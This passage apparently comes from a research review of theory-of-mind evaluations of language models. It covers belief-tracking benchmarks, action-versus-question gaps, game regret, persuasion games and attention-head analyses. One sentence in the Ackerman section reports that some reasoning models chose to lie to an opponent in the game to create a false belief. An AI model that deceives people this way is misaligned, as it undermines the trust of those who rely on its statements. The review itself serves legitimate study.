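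Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing understates what the models can do, though they accept that improvement with help doesn't prove the models already had the knowledge. Their measurements also depend on method. They found 26.2% for the Llama model on the "reasonable" questions, while Gu and colleagues had reported 54.6% for the same model, possibly because Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options, whereas Gu and colleagues had the model write its answer.

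The gap also varies between tests. According to Yadav and colleagues, RecToM, a 2026 benchmark, also shows a gap. On OpenToM, Saxena and colleagues found a difference of at most 8.5 percentage points between questions about characters' attitudes and questions that require several steps of reasoning about beliefs. On DynToM, which covers mental states that change over time, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. Neither dataset has matched questions about the same piece of knowledge, as SimpleToM does, so their small gaps are weaker evidence of whether a model uses what it has inferred.

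### Fruit and films

Someone who understands how beliefs lead to actions should be able to apply that understanding in an unfamiliar setting and infer the belief behind an action. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested GPT-4o for both. They take the word "theory" literally, as Hu and colleagues do in their strongest claim, and look for one causal model that connects mental states with behaviour.

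In the first task, Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each may hold apples, oranges or both. Jason may dislike one of the fruits but never both. The model is told which fruit he likes, what he believes is in each container and what is really there, then predicts which container he will open. If he behaves sensibly, he opens the nearby box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds fruit he likes.

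Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 243 combinations. Its predictions best matched a set of rules that accounts for Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. Simpler rules that left out one or more of these matched them less well, including one that always chose the box. Always choosing the box is a strong baseline because the box is the right answer 85% of the time.

The second task has the same structure, but Jason is at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each may be an action film, a romance or both, and Jason has beliefs about the films and preferences between the genres. Every fruit problem has a matching film problem, so a model that applied the same principles to both should give matching answers. GPT-4o's predictions still agreed best with the full set of rules, but less closely than in the fruit task, and its answers in the two settings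 correlated at only 0.48.

The two tasks aren't quite equivalent, however. Jason can take an orange from a box of mixed fruit and leave the apples, but he can't watch an action romance without the romance. If he dislikes romance, it might make sense to wait for a pure action film. There are 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. Sensible rules send Jason to the basket in 4 of them, and a viewer who waited for the unmixed film would choose the later option in 6. If a reader gave firm answers that differed only in those two extra cases, the correlation would be

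(4 × 21) / √(4 × 23 × 6 × 21) ≈ 0.78

The mismatch could therefore account for part of the shortfall, but 0.48 is still well below what a sensible reader would produce.

GPT-4o's answers were most consistent across the two settings when it had to infer a belief from an action, which is the inference closest to a false-belief test. Those answers correlated at 0.78, compared with 0.18 for inferences about what Jason likes.

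The last part of the study checked predictions against inferences within each setting. Suppose that Jason dislikes apples and walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he thinks the box holds only apples. If it is then told that Jason has that belief, it should predict that he walks to the basket. A stricter check uses Bayes' rule:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

The right-hand side comes from the model's own predictions of behaviour, so those predictions determine which beliefs it should infer. GPT-4o fell short on both checks in both settings.

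Muchovej and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated, but they were looking for near-perfect agreement, and failing to find it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. They didn't give people the same checks, so nobody knows how consistent a person would be. They tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and took its answers from next-word probabilities without letting it reason first. They expect other models to fail too, but their evidence doesn't extend to the models of 2026.

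### Tell, ask or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) has the model choose its own action in a text game, which it plays with a teammate, B, against two opponents. A player sees objects go into containers only while in the room. At the end, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can give up half a point to tell someone what is in the container or ask them about it, or it can pass and lose nothing.

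When the model knows the answer and B has to give it, the best move depends on what B believes:

| B's belief about the container | Team's points if the model passes | Team's points if it tells B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.5 |
| False | 0 | 0.5 |

A model that always tells B, or always passes, makes the right choice half the time. Ackerman tested 28 models and found that those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance at any of the game's tasks when they had to act without reasoning first.

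Ackerman ran two control experiments that help locate the problem in more capable models. One kept the scenarios but asked what B believed was in the container. The other replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, and the model still had to choose an action. The models answered without reasoning in both.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Say what B believes, when B is mistaken | 99.7% |
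| Choose an action from a list of what each player believes | 97.4% |
| Choose an action from the story | 64.3% |

If the models had worked out B's belief and then acted on it, succeeding at each step as often as they did when it was tested separately, they would have chosen correctly about 97% of the time (0.997 × 0.974). The averages come from six models for the question and seven for the actions. Of the seven, GPT-5.2-chat chose correctly 98.3% of the time, and the others between 53% and 63%.

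The comparison isn't quite fair, because the belief question covers only cases in which B is mistaken, while the action score also covers cases in which B is right. In a task that allows a fairer comparison, B either has a false belief or is still in the room and knows the answer. The models were right 95.0% of the time when asked whether B knew for certain, and they chose the right action 89.3% of the time, so the gap between stating what B knew and acting on it was small.

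Most of the mistakes therefore came when B had left the room but still had a true belief. In one example, everyone sees an orange go into the bag, then B leaves and nothing more happens to the bag. Claude Opus 4.6, without reasoning, gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. The models in earlier studies made a similar mistake in scripted stories when they treated anyone who had been away as having a false belief.

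The same models rarely told people things they already knew when the list of beliefs was provided, which counts against another possible explanation, that training to be helpful gave the models a general tendency to share information. Ackerman's explanation is that the models have trouble keeping track of beliefs in a form they can use to choose an action. In his follow-up tests, adding changes in what the players knew or believed lowered some scores, while adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect.

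Reasoning helped a great deal. When allowed to reason, Opus 4.6 noted that B had seen the orange go in, and passed. The best reasoning models were close to perfect on all the tasks. On ordinary theory-of-mind questions, however, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than similar models without reasoning, and that limiting the length of their reasoning improved their scores. The results may differ because a question about a belief already directs the model to that belief, while in Ackerman's game the model has to consider it without being prompted.

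Without reasoning, even the newest models failed at one task, recognising their own ignorance. If the model's character leaves while others stay in the room, someone could move the object, so the model should ask B. The models without reasoning usually chose to pass instead of asking. They also did poorly when Ackerman asked whether they knew for certain what the container held, averaging 61.5%, so the failure wasn't limited to choosing what to do.

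With reasoning, some models gave up half a point to lie to an opponent who would otherwise have answered correctly. They were trying to create a belief, which goes beyond responding to one.

### Moving people and objects to create a belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, made creating beliefs the whole task and ruled out talking. Their model gets a list of goals, such as:

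- The laptop ends up in reception.
- Olivia ends up in the cafeteria.
- She thinks the laptop is still in the break room.

The model can move people between rooms, move objects between rooms and containers, and change an object's properties. To achieve these goals, it can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then take the laptop to reception. Olivia doesn't see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break room. If the model moved the laptop before sending her away, all the people and objects could still end up in the right places, but she would know where the laptop was.

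Slater and colleagues adapted ExploreToM's story generator to track what every character has seen. They wrote 120 sets of goals and placed each in five settings: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. Of the resulting 600 tasks, 440 include at least one false belief. Some goals are second order, such as making Olivia believe that Liam believes something.

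Each task has a matching question-and-answer version. The program writes a story in which the goals come true, and the model answers a question about each goal: where Olivia believes the laptop is, where she is and where the laptop is. The model passes only if every answer is right. Comparing the two versions shows whether a model that fails the questions also fails to bring about the same beliefs.

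The false-belief tasks are more revealing because a model can often create a true belief just by letting a character watch. Going by the published differences between groups, Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, passed about 88% of the true-belief action tasks, close to GPT-5's 87.5%. It passed 1 of the 440 false-belief tasks, and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed none.

The next table compares the stronger models on the false-belief tasks. The last two columns give the total pass rate for each version, calculated from the other columns.

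| Model | Passed both | Only the questions | Only the action | Failed both | Questions | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 | 84.1% | 33.6% |

These four models rank in opposite orders on the two versions. Gemini did best on the questions and worst on the actions, while GPT-5 did the reverse. The question scores differ only slightly, but someone who chose a model by them would not have expected Gemini to fail two-thirds of the action tasks.

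Claude Sonnet 4.5's results fit the usual assumption that answering questions is easier than acting. It passed the questions but failed the action on 172 tasks, while the reverse happened on 26. It was also more likely to fail the action on tasks whose questions it had failed (59 of 85, or 69%) than on tasks overall (52.5%).

GPT-5 doesn't fit. It passed the action alone slightly more often than the questions alone, and the difference between its two pass rates could easily be chance. Failing the questions told little about whether it would fail the action. It failed the action on 28 of the 102 tasks whose questions it had failed, or 27.5%, compared with 20.5% overall. Slater and colleagues express this as a "normalised failure lift":

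(P(action fails | questions fail) − P(action fails)) / (1 − P(action fails))

The measure is 1 if failing the questions guarantees failing the action, and 0 if it makes no difference. It is 0.356 for Sonnet and 0.088 for GPT-5. When Slater and colleagues added harder tasks with more goals, GPT-5's figure fell to 0.054, so the figure isn't low just because the original tasks were too easy for it.

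### Why acting might be easier than answering

There are often several ways to give Olivia a false belief, and a model that acts can choose a short sequence of moves, which is easier to keep track of than a long one. In the question version, the model has to follow whatever sequence the program wrote. Acting also requires planning, but a model that plans well may avoid complications it would have to deal with as a reader.

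The action version also gives a model more opportunity to reason, because Slater and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per step and an action task takes several steps. They suggest another explanation, that training models to act as agents may have made GPT-5 better at problems in that form. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

GPT-5's failures on the two versions of a task may also be weakly linked because its performance is inconsistent. The comparison counts one result for each version. If GPT-5 fails a fifth of the tasks more or less at random, its failures on the two versions will rarely coincide, even if it uses the same ability for both. Researchers could check this by giving GPT-5 the same questions twice. If its first set of failures predicted the second well but didn't predict its failures in action, that would be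 better evidence that the two versions measure different things.

Whichever explanation is right, a wrong answer from GPT-5 is poor evidence that it can't use the belief in question. On 74 tasks, it created the required beliefs after getting at least one question about the matching story wrong. For the other three models, right answers are poor evidence that they can act on what others believe.

### People and settings

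Forty people recruited online did 15 action tasks each and passed 54.8% of those with false beliefs. GPT-5 passed 79.5% and Sonnet 47.5%, though the difference between people and Sonnet could be due to chance. The participants weren't given the question version, so the study can't show whether people find answering questions easier than acting.

The human score is only a rough basis for comparison. Participants first had to pass two practice tasks, which removed anyone who couldn't work the controls or didn't understand the rules. They also dragged people and objects around a picture of the rooms, while the models worked from text. Slater and colleagues added the picture because people had done unexpectedly badly with text alone. The interface evidently affects the score, so GPT-5's lead doesn't show that it understands beliefs better than people do.

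Slater and colleagues also report that the models' scores varied more between the five settings than people's did. A task has the same structure at a wedding as in a hospital, so a model that relied only on who saw what should do equally well in both. The researchers suggest that the models may depend more on associations between words, whereas people seem to use one general ability.

The figures for false-belief tasks are weak support for that. The standard deviation of the pass rate across settings, calculated from the published variances, was about 2 percentage points for people, 4 for GPT-5 and 4.5 for Sonnet. But each setting has only 88 false-belief tasks, and chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to

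√(0.795 × 0.205 / 88) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 points, for a model with GPT-5's pass rate. The same calculation gives about 5 points for Sonnet.

Other results suggest more strongly that the setting affects the models' performance. On true-belief tasks, GPT-5's standard deviation was about 10 points, compared with about 6 expected from chance and 4 observed in people. Across all the models and both versions of the tasks, the odds of success were 27% lower at the wedding reception than in the government building. But the apparent effect is too small to explain why most of the models are so much worse at acting on beliefs than at answering questions about them.

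## Taking part in a live conversation

The models in Slater and colleagues' study created beliefs by moving people and objects, without speaking to anyone. In live dialogue, a model acts mainly through what it says. As in the example of John and his book, it has to notice without being asked that its partner's belief matters, and its reply can change that belief.

The model also has access only to its own side of the exchange. Suppose a user asks for a reminder about Tuesday's meeting, but an email the user pasted in earlier moved the meeting to Wednesday. The model's input doesn't show whether the user read the email, forgot it or knows about a later change. A reader of FANToM's conversations, by contrast, sees everything that every speaker says.

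*Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (2025) argues that tests should reflect this kind of interaction and what users need from it. Few experiments include all of these features, and several use a partner much simpler than a person.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer et al. argue that tests in which a model reads as an outsider can't show how it will treat a partner. They call the ability to predict what others will do "literal theory of mind" and the ability to adapt to them "functional theory of mind".

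When a person predicts that an opponent in Rock, Paper, Scissors will play Rock, we assume they will use the prediction and play Paper. Testing people's predictions therefore helps us learn how they act, but it is much less informative for an agent that reasons one way when it answers a question and another way when it chooses a move. Riemer et al. think language models are like this, and cite the contradictory answers that models gave about the same fact in FANToM.

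To measure adaptation, they use regret, which is the number of points a player loses by not playing the best strategy against a particular partner. If the player earns r_t points in round t and the best strategy would earn r*_t, the regret over T rounds is

(r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

They also ask the model to predict the partner's moves, then calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to those predictions. If the imaginary player does well and the model does badly, the model had the information it needed but didn't act on it.

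In the simplest experiment, the partner plays the same move for 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays Rock, the best strategy earns 1 point per round, while a player who chooses at random averages 0, a regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
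|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |

Llama 2 predicted almost all of the other player's moves but played barely better than chance. The instruction-tuned Chat version was slightly worse at predicting and slightly better at playing. Riemer et al. suggest that training on requests and replies makes a model better at making decisions but somewhat worse at continuing a text.

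Riemer et al. argue that choosing the three moves equally often, as Llama 2 did, protects a player against the worst possible opponent but gives up the chance to beat the actual one. A game theorist might defend this strategy because it is the only one that no opponent can exploit, but language models mostly deal with people, who are rarely perfect opponents and often aren't opponents at all.

The results were similar in a coordination game and in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or betray the other. Riemer et al. included games with different incentives partly to check that generosity wasn't why the models were losing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as a gap between knowing and doing.

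### Other reasons for not playing Paper

A model can adapt poorly for reasons other than failing to use what it knows about a partner. In another experiment, Riemer et al. told Llama 3 70B Instruct the partner's next move, so it had nothing to infer about the partner and only had to pick the winning reply. Its regret was still 0.24 per round, or 0.15 when the instructions stressed earning as many points as possible, compared with 0.08 for the simple program, which had to learn from experience. When Riemer et al. removed the record of earlier rounds, the model's regret rose to 1.28, worse than random play.

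So part of the problem was working out which move wins. Riemer et al. reach a similar conclusion because the model did better at Rock, Paper, Scissors without the payoff table than with it. They blame the difficulty of reasoning over a long record of moves and points. A model with that difficulty would play badly even if it understood its partner perfectly.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers prompt the model. Mixtral predicted 96.7% of moves when it continued a record of the game. After fifty rounds of Rock, "Rock" is the obvious next word, so repeating a pattern is enough for a high score. When Riemer et al. put the same task as a question, Mixtral predicted only 59.6% of moves. Its regret was 0.88, and following its own predictions would have lowered that to 0.61. When it reasoned step by step, its predictions were no better than chance, and it played better than it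 would have by following them.

A small reasoning model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, showed the opposite pattern to the original result. Its regret against one-move partners was 0.07, about as low as the simple program's, although it predicted only 63.7% of their moves. Riemer et al. count this in favour of their view, because it shows that a model can be good at either prediction or adaptation without being good at the other. The result also shows that language models can adapt to a very simple partner.

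The same model did worse with partners that copied its previous move. Its regret at Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the program. In the prisoner's dilemma it lost 4.79 points per round, compared with 0.25 for the program, even though it predicted 88.9% of its partner's moves. But it beat the program against a copying partner in the coordination game. Playing against a copying partner is closer to a conversation, because what the model does now affects what the partner does next.

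Another difficulty is that a partner who always plays Rock doesn't act on beliefs. The simple program does well by counting moves, and nobody would say it attributes mental states. Riemer et al. accept this and use "theory of mind" for a kind of behaviour that doesn't require an inner model of the partner. Their experiments support the claim that good predictions don't guarantee sensible actions, but not the claim that models attribute beliefs and then ignore them.

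They also propose finding games in which adaptation matters by taking the best strategy against one partner and measuring its regret against others, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score. Always playing Paper has a regret of 0 against Rock, 1 against Paper and 2 against Scissors, an average of 1 per round. Based on this measure, they recommend richer games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players reason about what others know.

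Riemer et al. call existing benchmarks "broken" and discuss whether the word is too strong. They accept that literal theory of mind is enough for someone who only wants a model to forecast what a customer will do and will make the decision themselves. But they point out that people increasingly let models act, and that even a model that only gives advice is more useful if it can recommend what to do.

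### One writer or two

If a single model writes a whole conversation, it can look socially skilled without having to deal with a partner's hidden knowledge. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured how much difference this makes. They used 90 social situations, such as haggling over a chair or finding a mutual friend at a party, and gave each of two characters a private goal. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral then produced conversations in three ways:

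- In Script mode, one model knew both characters' secrets and goals and wrote the whole conversation at once.
- In Agents mode, two copies of the model each played one character and knew only that character's private information.
- In Mindreaders mode, two copies took turns, but each could see the other's private information.

GPT-4 graded how well the characters achieved their goals. Overall, they did significantly better in Script and Mindreaders modes than in Agents mode. When searching for a mutual friend, they did about as well in Mindreaders mode as in Script mode, so access to the other character's information seems to explain the difference from Agents mode. When haggling, they did better in Script mode than in Mindreaders mode, so having one writer for both characters also helped.

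In Script mode, the single writer would have a character ask a stranger about exactly the right friend almost straight away. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation, compared with 39% in Agents mode. Haggling ended in a sale 94% of the time in Script mode and 30% of the time in Agents mode.

Neither comparison shows how much of the gap comes from the models' shortcomings. Two people who have never met also need time to find a mutual friend, and a buyer who can't get a good price may be right to walk away. Even a perfect speaker would do worse without knowing the other person's secrets. Zhou and colleagues did not have pairs of people play the same situations, so we don't know how far the models in Agents mode fell short of what was possible.

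Zhou and colleagues found clearer evidence of a problem when they trained GPT-3.5 on more than a thousand of its own scripts and put it back in Agents mode. It then reached a sale in 93% of haggling conversations, probably because it tended to agree, not because it bargained better. But it barely improved at finding mutual friends. In one conversation, it asked about one person after another as if it expected to guess the right name, which works only for a writer who has seen both lists of friends.

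Human judges found the scripts more natural than the conversations between separate models, which tended to be wordy and repetitive. A script can therefore seem more realistic even though its writer has avoided the main difficulty of a real conversation.

Later work with GPT-4o suggests that scripts also leak private facts. In one script from *Resonant Minds* (Shangguan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Kai mentions only "a personal situation" and Chen replies that family comes first, although Kai hasn't mentioned family. An automatic grader scored how well the characters kept their secrets, from −10 to 0. Script mode averaged −2.33 and separate agents −1.77. A third system, in which each agent inferred its partner's state of mind before choosing among several replies, averaged −1.01.

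The difference between scripts and separate agents is small on a ten-point scale. Twenty-two human raters scored the two about the same for keeping secrets, giving the scripts 3.49 out of 5 and the separate agents 3.41. Chen's reply may also reveal less than it seems to, since "a personal situation" often means a family matter. The third system scored best with both the raters and the automatic grader, but it differed from the ordinary agents in several ways, so its inferences about the partner may not explain its higher scores.

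Researchers can use separate agents to test whether a listener takes account of what a speaker knows. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, built 200 simulations in which each character has its own memory. In one, a character asks, "Can you open the window?" when the window's handle is broken. If only the listener knows this, the question is a request, and the listener should explain that the window won't open. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker is probably asking whether the window can still be opened.

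When GPT-4o mini chose the listener's next action from four options, it often picked one that didn't fit the characters' beliefs, even when its character's memory stated what the speaker knew. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that earlier successes may have come from associations between words. The model could also have chosen wrongly because it misunderstood the indirect request, since it had to interpret the question as well as track who knew about the handle. The model was also small, and it answered multiple-choice questions rather than conversing freely.

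### Finding out what a partner knows

A speaker who doesn't know what a partner believes can ask. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this with a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader and a partner discuss three proposals that each affect three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the partner knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes.

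Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the partner, who dislikes fast development, currently prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A will slow development and C will speed it up, the partner switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B will slow development and raise public trust, which the partner likes, the partner chooses B. Moore and colleagues set up every game so that the persuader, who can't lie, wins by revealing two particular facts but loses by revealing everything.

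The partner is a program that always chooses the best proposal given what it has learned. It answers questions about its knowledge and preferences truthfully but never volunteers anything. In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the partner knows and wants, while in the other the persuader has to ask. A persuader who reveals facts at random wins about 7.5% of the time.

When the information was visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When it was hidden, people won 29% and o1-preview did significantly worse, though the study reports inconsistent figures for the model, from about 10% to 20%.

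The messages help explain the reversal. People asked about everything the partner knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 29% after eight, but the models did no better in longer conversations.

A general habit of sharing too much can't explain this, because o1-preview almost never revealed too much when it could see the partner's preferences. It could also use answers once it had them. It won 60% of games when Moore and colleagues showed it an example of a successful game, and 80% when they made it choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn, though each figure comes from only 20 games. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences didn't improve its results. It seems to have struggled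 mainly to organise a conversation around what it still needed to find out.

In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a newer reasoning model, o3, and replaced the program with people. They first gave human partners a set of preferences to act on, then let other partners use their own. The table shows how often the persuader won.

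| Partner | Persuader | Information hidden | Information visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program with hidden information, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game, while people asked 6.1. o3 also revealed too much, giving the partner 5.3 facts per game compared with people's 2.5. Against people with assigned preferences, it averaged only 0.4 questions per game and still won about half of its games. Its lead over human persuaders in those games could be due to chance, but its lead when the information was visible was statistically significant.

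The same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of o3's hidden games. People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they wanted, with questions such as "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?" When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, whereas a person might accept the one the persuader favoured. Judged by their assigned preferences, the human partners weren't being fooled, since their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been and were better in 19% of games.

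The results with people come from small samples. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of the 413 games with assigned preferences because the partner's first choice, made before the conversation, didn't match those preferences. That left 43 hidden games for o3 and 44 for people. When partners used their own preferences, only 23 hidden and 18 visible games with o3 remained.

Moore and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that o3 associates cues with likely behaviour, while people understand how beliefs and desires cause it. They acknowledge that o3's failures against the program could also come from trouble with planning, limited working memory or an unusually uncooperative partner. Success with people is no easier to interpret, because a partner may explain what they want without being asked. A researcher who saw only the conversations with people might credit o3 with finding out what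 its partners thought, even though it hardly asked them.

### When the user states the false belief

Sometimes a user states a false belief outright. A user might write, "I believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Do I believe that it is?" The right answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief, not the wall. A model that strongly tends to correct mistakes may answer no.

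*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) uses true and false statements to test whether models recognize what the user believes, and what a third person, Mary or James, believes. If a model accepts that Mary holds a false belief but not that the user does, it must be treating the two people differently, not simply confusing belief with fact. A model that corrects the user may well understand what the user thinks and still put the facts first, as its training encourages.

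In practice, a good answer would acknowledge the user's mistaken belief and then correct it. If the user accepts the correction, the model should stop treating them as mistaken. The prompts are single turns, so they can't show whether a model does this.

### Do better vignette scores make a better partner?

Developers have tried to improve theory of mind in language models and have usually judged their success with stories. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, checked whether the improvement carries over to conversation. They applied four methods to GPT-4o and the small model Llama 3.1 8B:

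- Foresee and reflect: instructions to anticipate what the user will need next.
- Perspective-taking: instructions to consider what the user knows and wants before answering.
- Training on ExploreToM stories with the correct answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers to such stories (Llama only).

The researchers adapted the methods to conversation, for example by replacing a character's name in the training stories with "I". They then tested the models with simulated users on school and college questions, coding and document editing, and scored the models' replies in two sets of counselling conversations. The table shows accuracy on a first-person version of Hi-ToM and on the school and college questions, and the overall score on one of the counselling sets.

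| Model | Hi-ToM stories | School and college questions | Counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 83.2% | 7.37 |
| with foresee and reflect | 50.7% | 83.4% | 7.58 |
| with perspective-taking | 51.3% | 82.6% | 7.58 |
| with story training | 52.0% | 83.3% | 7.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 71.4% | 7.37 |
| with foresee and reflect | 38.8% | 71.0% | 7.39 |
| with perspective-taking | 37.5% | 69.9% | 7.49 |
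| with story training | 38.1% | 69.6% | 7.36 |
| with reinforcement learning | not reported | 70.8% | 7.38 |

No method brought a significant gain in maths, physics, moral reasoning, coding or editing. The only significant change on the school and college questions was a drop in Llama's physics score from 74.8% to 68.2% after story training. GPT-4o's accuracy on moral questions rose by 2.6 to 4.3 points. This is suggestive because those questions are about people, but the rise could be due to chance.

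The coding test was too small to detect a modest improvement. It had 100 tasks, and if a model solves about half of them, the difference between two versions has to reach roughly

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points, before it stands out from chance. The observed changes ranged from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 1, so they don't point to a hidden benefit, but they can't exclude a small one.

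The improvements on stories were also small, ranging from 1.7 to 5.3 points on Hi-ToM. On a similar version of ToMi, perspective-taking seems to have slightly lowered both models' scores. Such small gains probably wouldn't make a model noticeably better at helping someone with code.

Reinforcement learning is a fairer test because it raised Llama's ToMi score from 60.5% to 80.6%. Llama's accuracy on the school and college questions still fell slightly, as did its document-editing score, while its coding score rose by about a point. This is the study's best evidence that a large gain on stories need not help in conversation, though it comes from one small model.

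In counselling, both sets of instructions improved GPT-4o's overall scores significantly, by up to 0.21 points. Story training also helped significantly on the second counselling set. Llama gained less, and both kinds of training lowered its ethics ratings. Reinforcement learning lowered them from 5.85 to 5.50 on one set and from 5.92 to 5.52 on the other.

GPT-4o's gains may not come from better theory of mind. The foresee-and-reflect instructions also tell the model to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone" and to add information the user might need, which could raise a score for empathy without making the model any better at working out what the user thinks. Gong and colleagues could have tested this by adding a version with instructions only for a supportive tone and thorough answers.

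They also had 100 people talk to the models about a problem such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from the original model and its altered versions. They showed no reliable preference among the versions of either GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94). Among the GPT-4o versions, foresee and reflect ranked first 29.1% of the time and the original 21.9%. The Llama version trained by reinforcement learning ranked first 11.3% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the original.

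The ranking method may have hidden some differences. After each round, the conversation continued from the reply the participant had ranked first, so every version had the same history. A model that was good at drawing out a user's worries over several turns could not build on its own questions unless the participant had ranked its previous reply first. The study is therefore better evidence about single replies within a conversation than about how well a model conducts a whole conversation.

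Gong and colleagues tested whether raising a model's vignette score makes it a better partner. They didn't test whether models with higher scores tend to be better partners, which could be true even if their methods don't make a model a better partner. Similarly, coaching for an intelligence test may raise someone's score without making them better at their job, although people with higher scores may do better on average.

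The study's figures offer only a hint, from two models, of whether vignette scores predict conversational skill. GPT-4o beats Llama by 15.5 points on Hi-ToM and by 11.8 points on the school and college questions, but the two start out level on one counselling set, and Llama is slightly ahead on the other. GPT-4o's leads could simply reflect its greater general ability. For a firmer answer, researchers would need to give many models both kinds of test and check whether vignette scores still predict conversational skill after accounting for general ability.

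## What happens inside the model when it passes

A model's answers don't show how it arrived at them, whether it reads a story or talks to a partner. A new story can rule out one shortcut, but another rule may also fit the new answers. With an open model, researchers can begin to study the computation itself, as Hu and colleagues recommend, by changing one part and checking whether the answer changes.

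### Copying one component's output

Each layer of a model represents each word as numbers called activations. Small components called attention heads help to revise these numbers from one layer to the next. A head gives every earlier word a weight and passes information from the most heavily weighted words to the current one. At the end of "John thinks the book is in the", a head may give most of its weight to the earlier word "box", which makes "box" more likely as the next word.

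To find out what a head contributes, researchers run the model on one prompt, save the head's output, and substitute it for the same head's output on a second prompt. If the answer changes, the head's output carries something the answer depends on. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used a related technique when they added a "thinks" direction to a model's activations.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

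Sahin and colleagues tested all 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and repeated part of the work on Google's Gemma 2 27B. In one of their three stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The model has to predict where Alice would go to find it. In the true-belief version, she watches Bob move the truck before she leaves.

Two other tasks have the same structure but no beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before or after Bob moves it, and the question is where the truck is in the photograph. The other is a few lines of Python. The line `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of list `a`, so `b` keeps its old value when the program later changes `a`. The line `b = a` gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

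A head could carry either the answer itself or the information that Alice's belief no longer matches the world. To tell which, Sahin and colleagues varied one and held the other fixed. The table gives an example of each comparison. In both, they copied a head's output from a story in which the truck moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while Alice is away, so the right answer is Juniper Lane.

| Story that receives the output | Right answer | If the head carries the mismatch | If the head carries the answer |
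|---|---|---|---|
| Truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice watches | Juniper Lane | Shift towards Elm Avenue | No change |
| Truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane while Alice is away | Elm Avenue | No change | Shift towards Juniper Lane |

In the first row, a head that carries the mismatch pushes the model towards a place that is wrong in both stories. The size of the push is

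[log p′(Elm) − log p′(Juniper)] − [log p(Elm) − log p(Juniper)]

where p is the probability before the substitution and p′ the probability after it.

The heads that carried the mismatch were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of Qwen's 48, and those that carried the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. Across all heads, the mismatch and answer scores correlated at only 0.26. When the mismatch and the answer both differed between the stories, the sum of a head's two scores predicted its effect almost perfectly (r = 0.98). Sahin and colleagues infer that one group of heads detects whether Alice's information is out of date and a later group retrieves the corresponding place.

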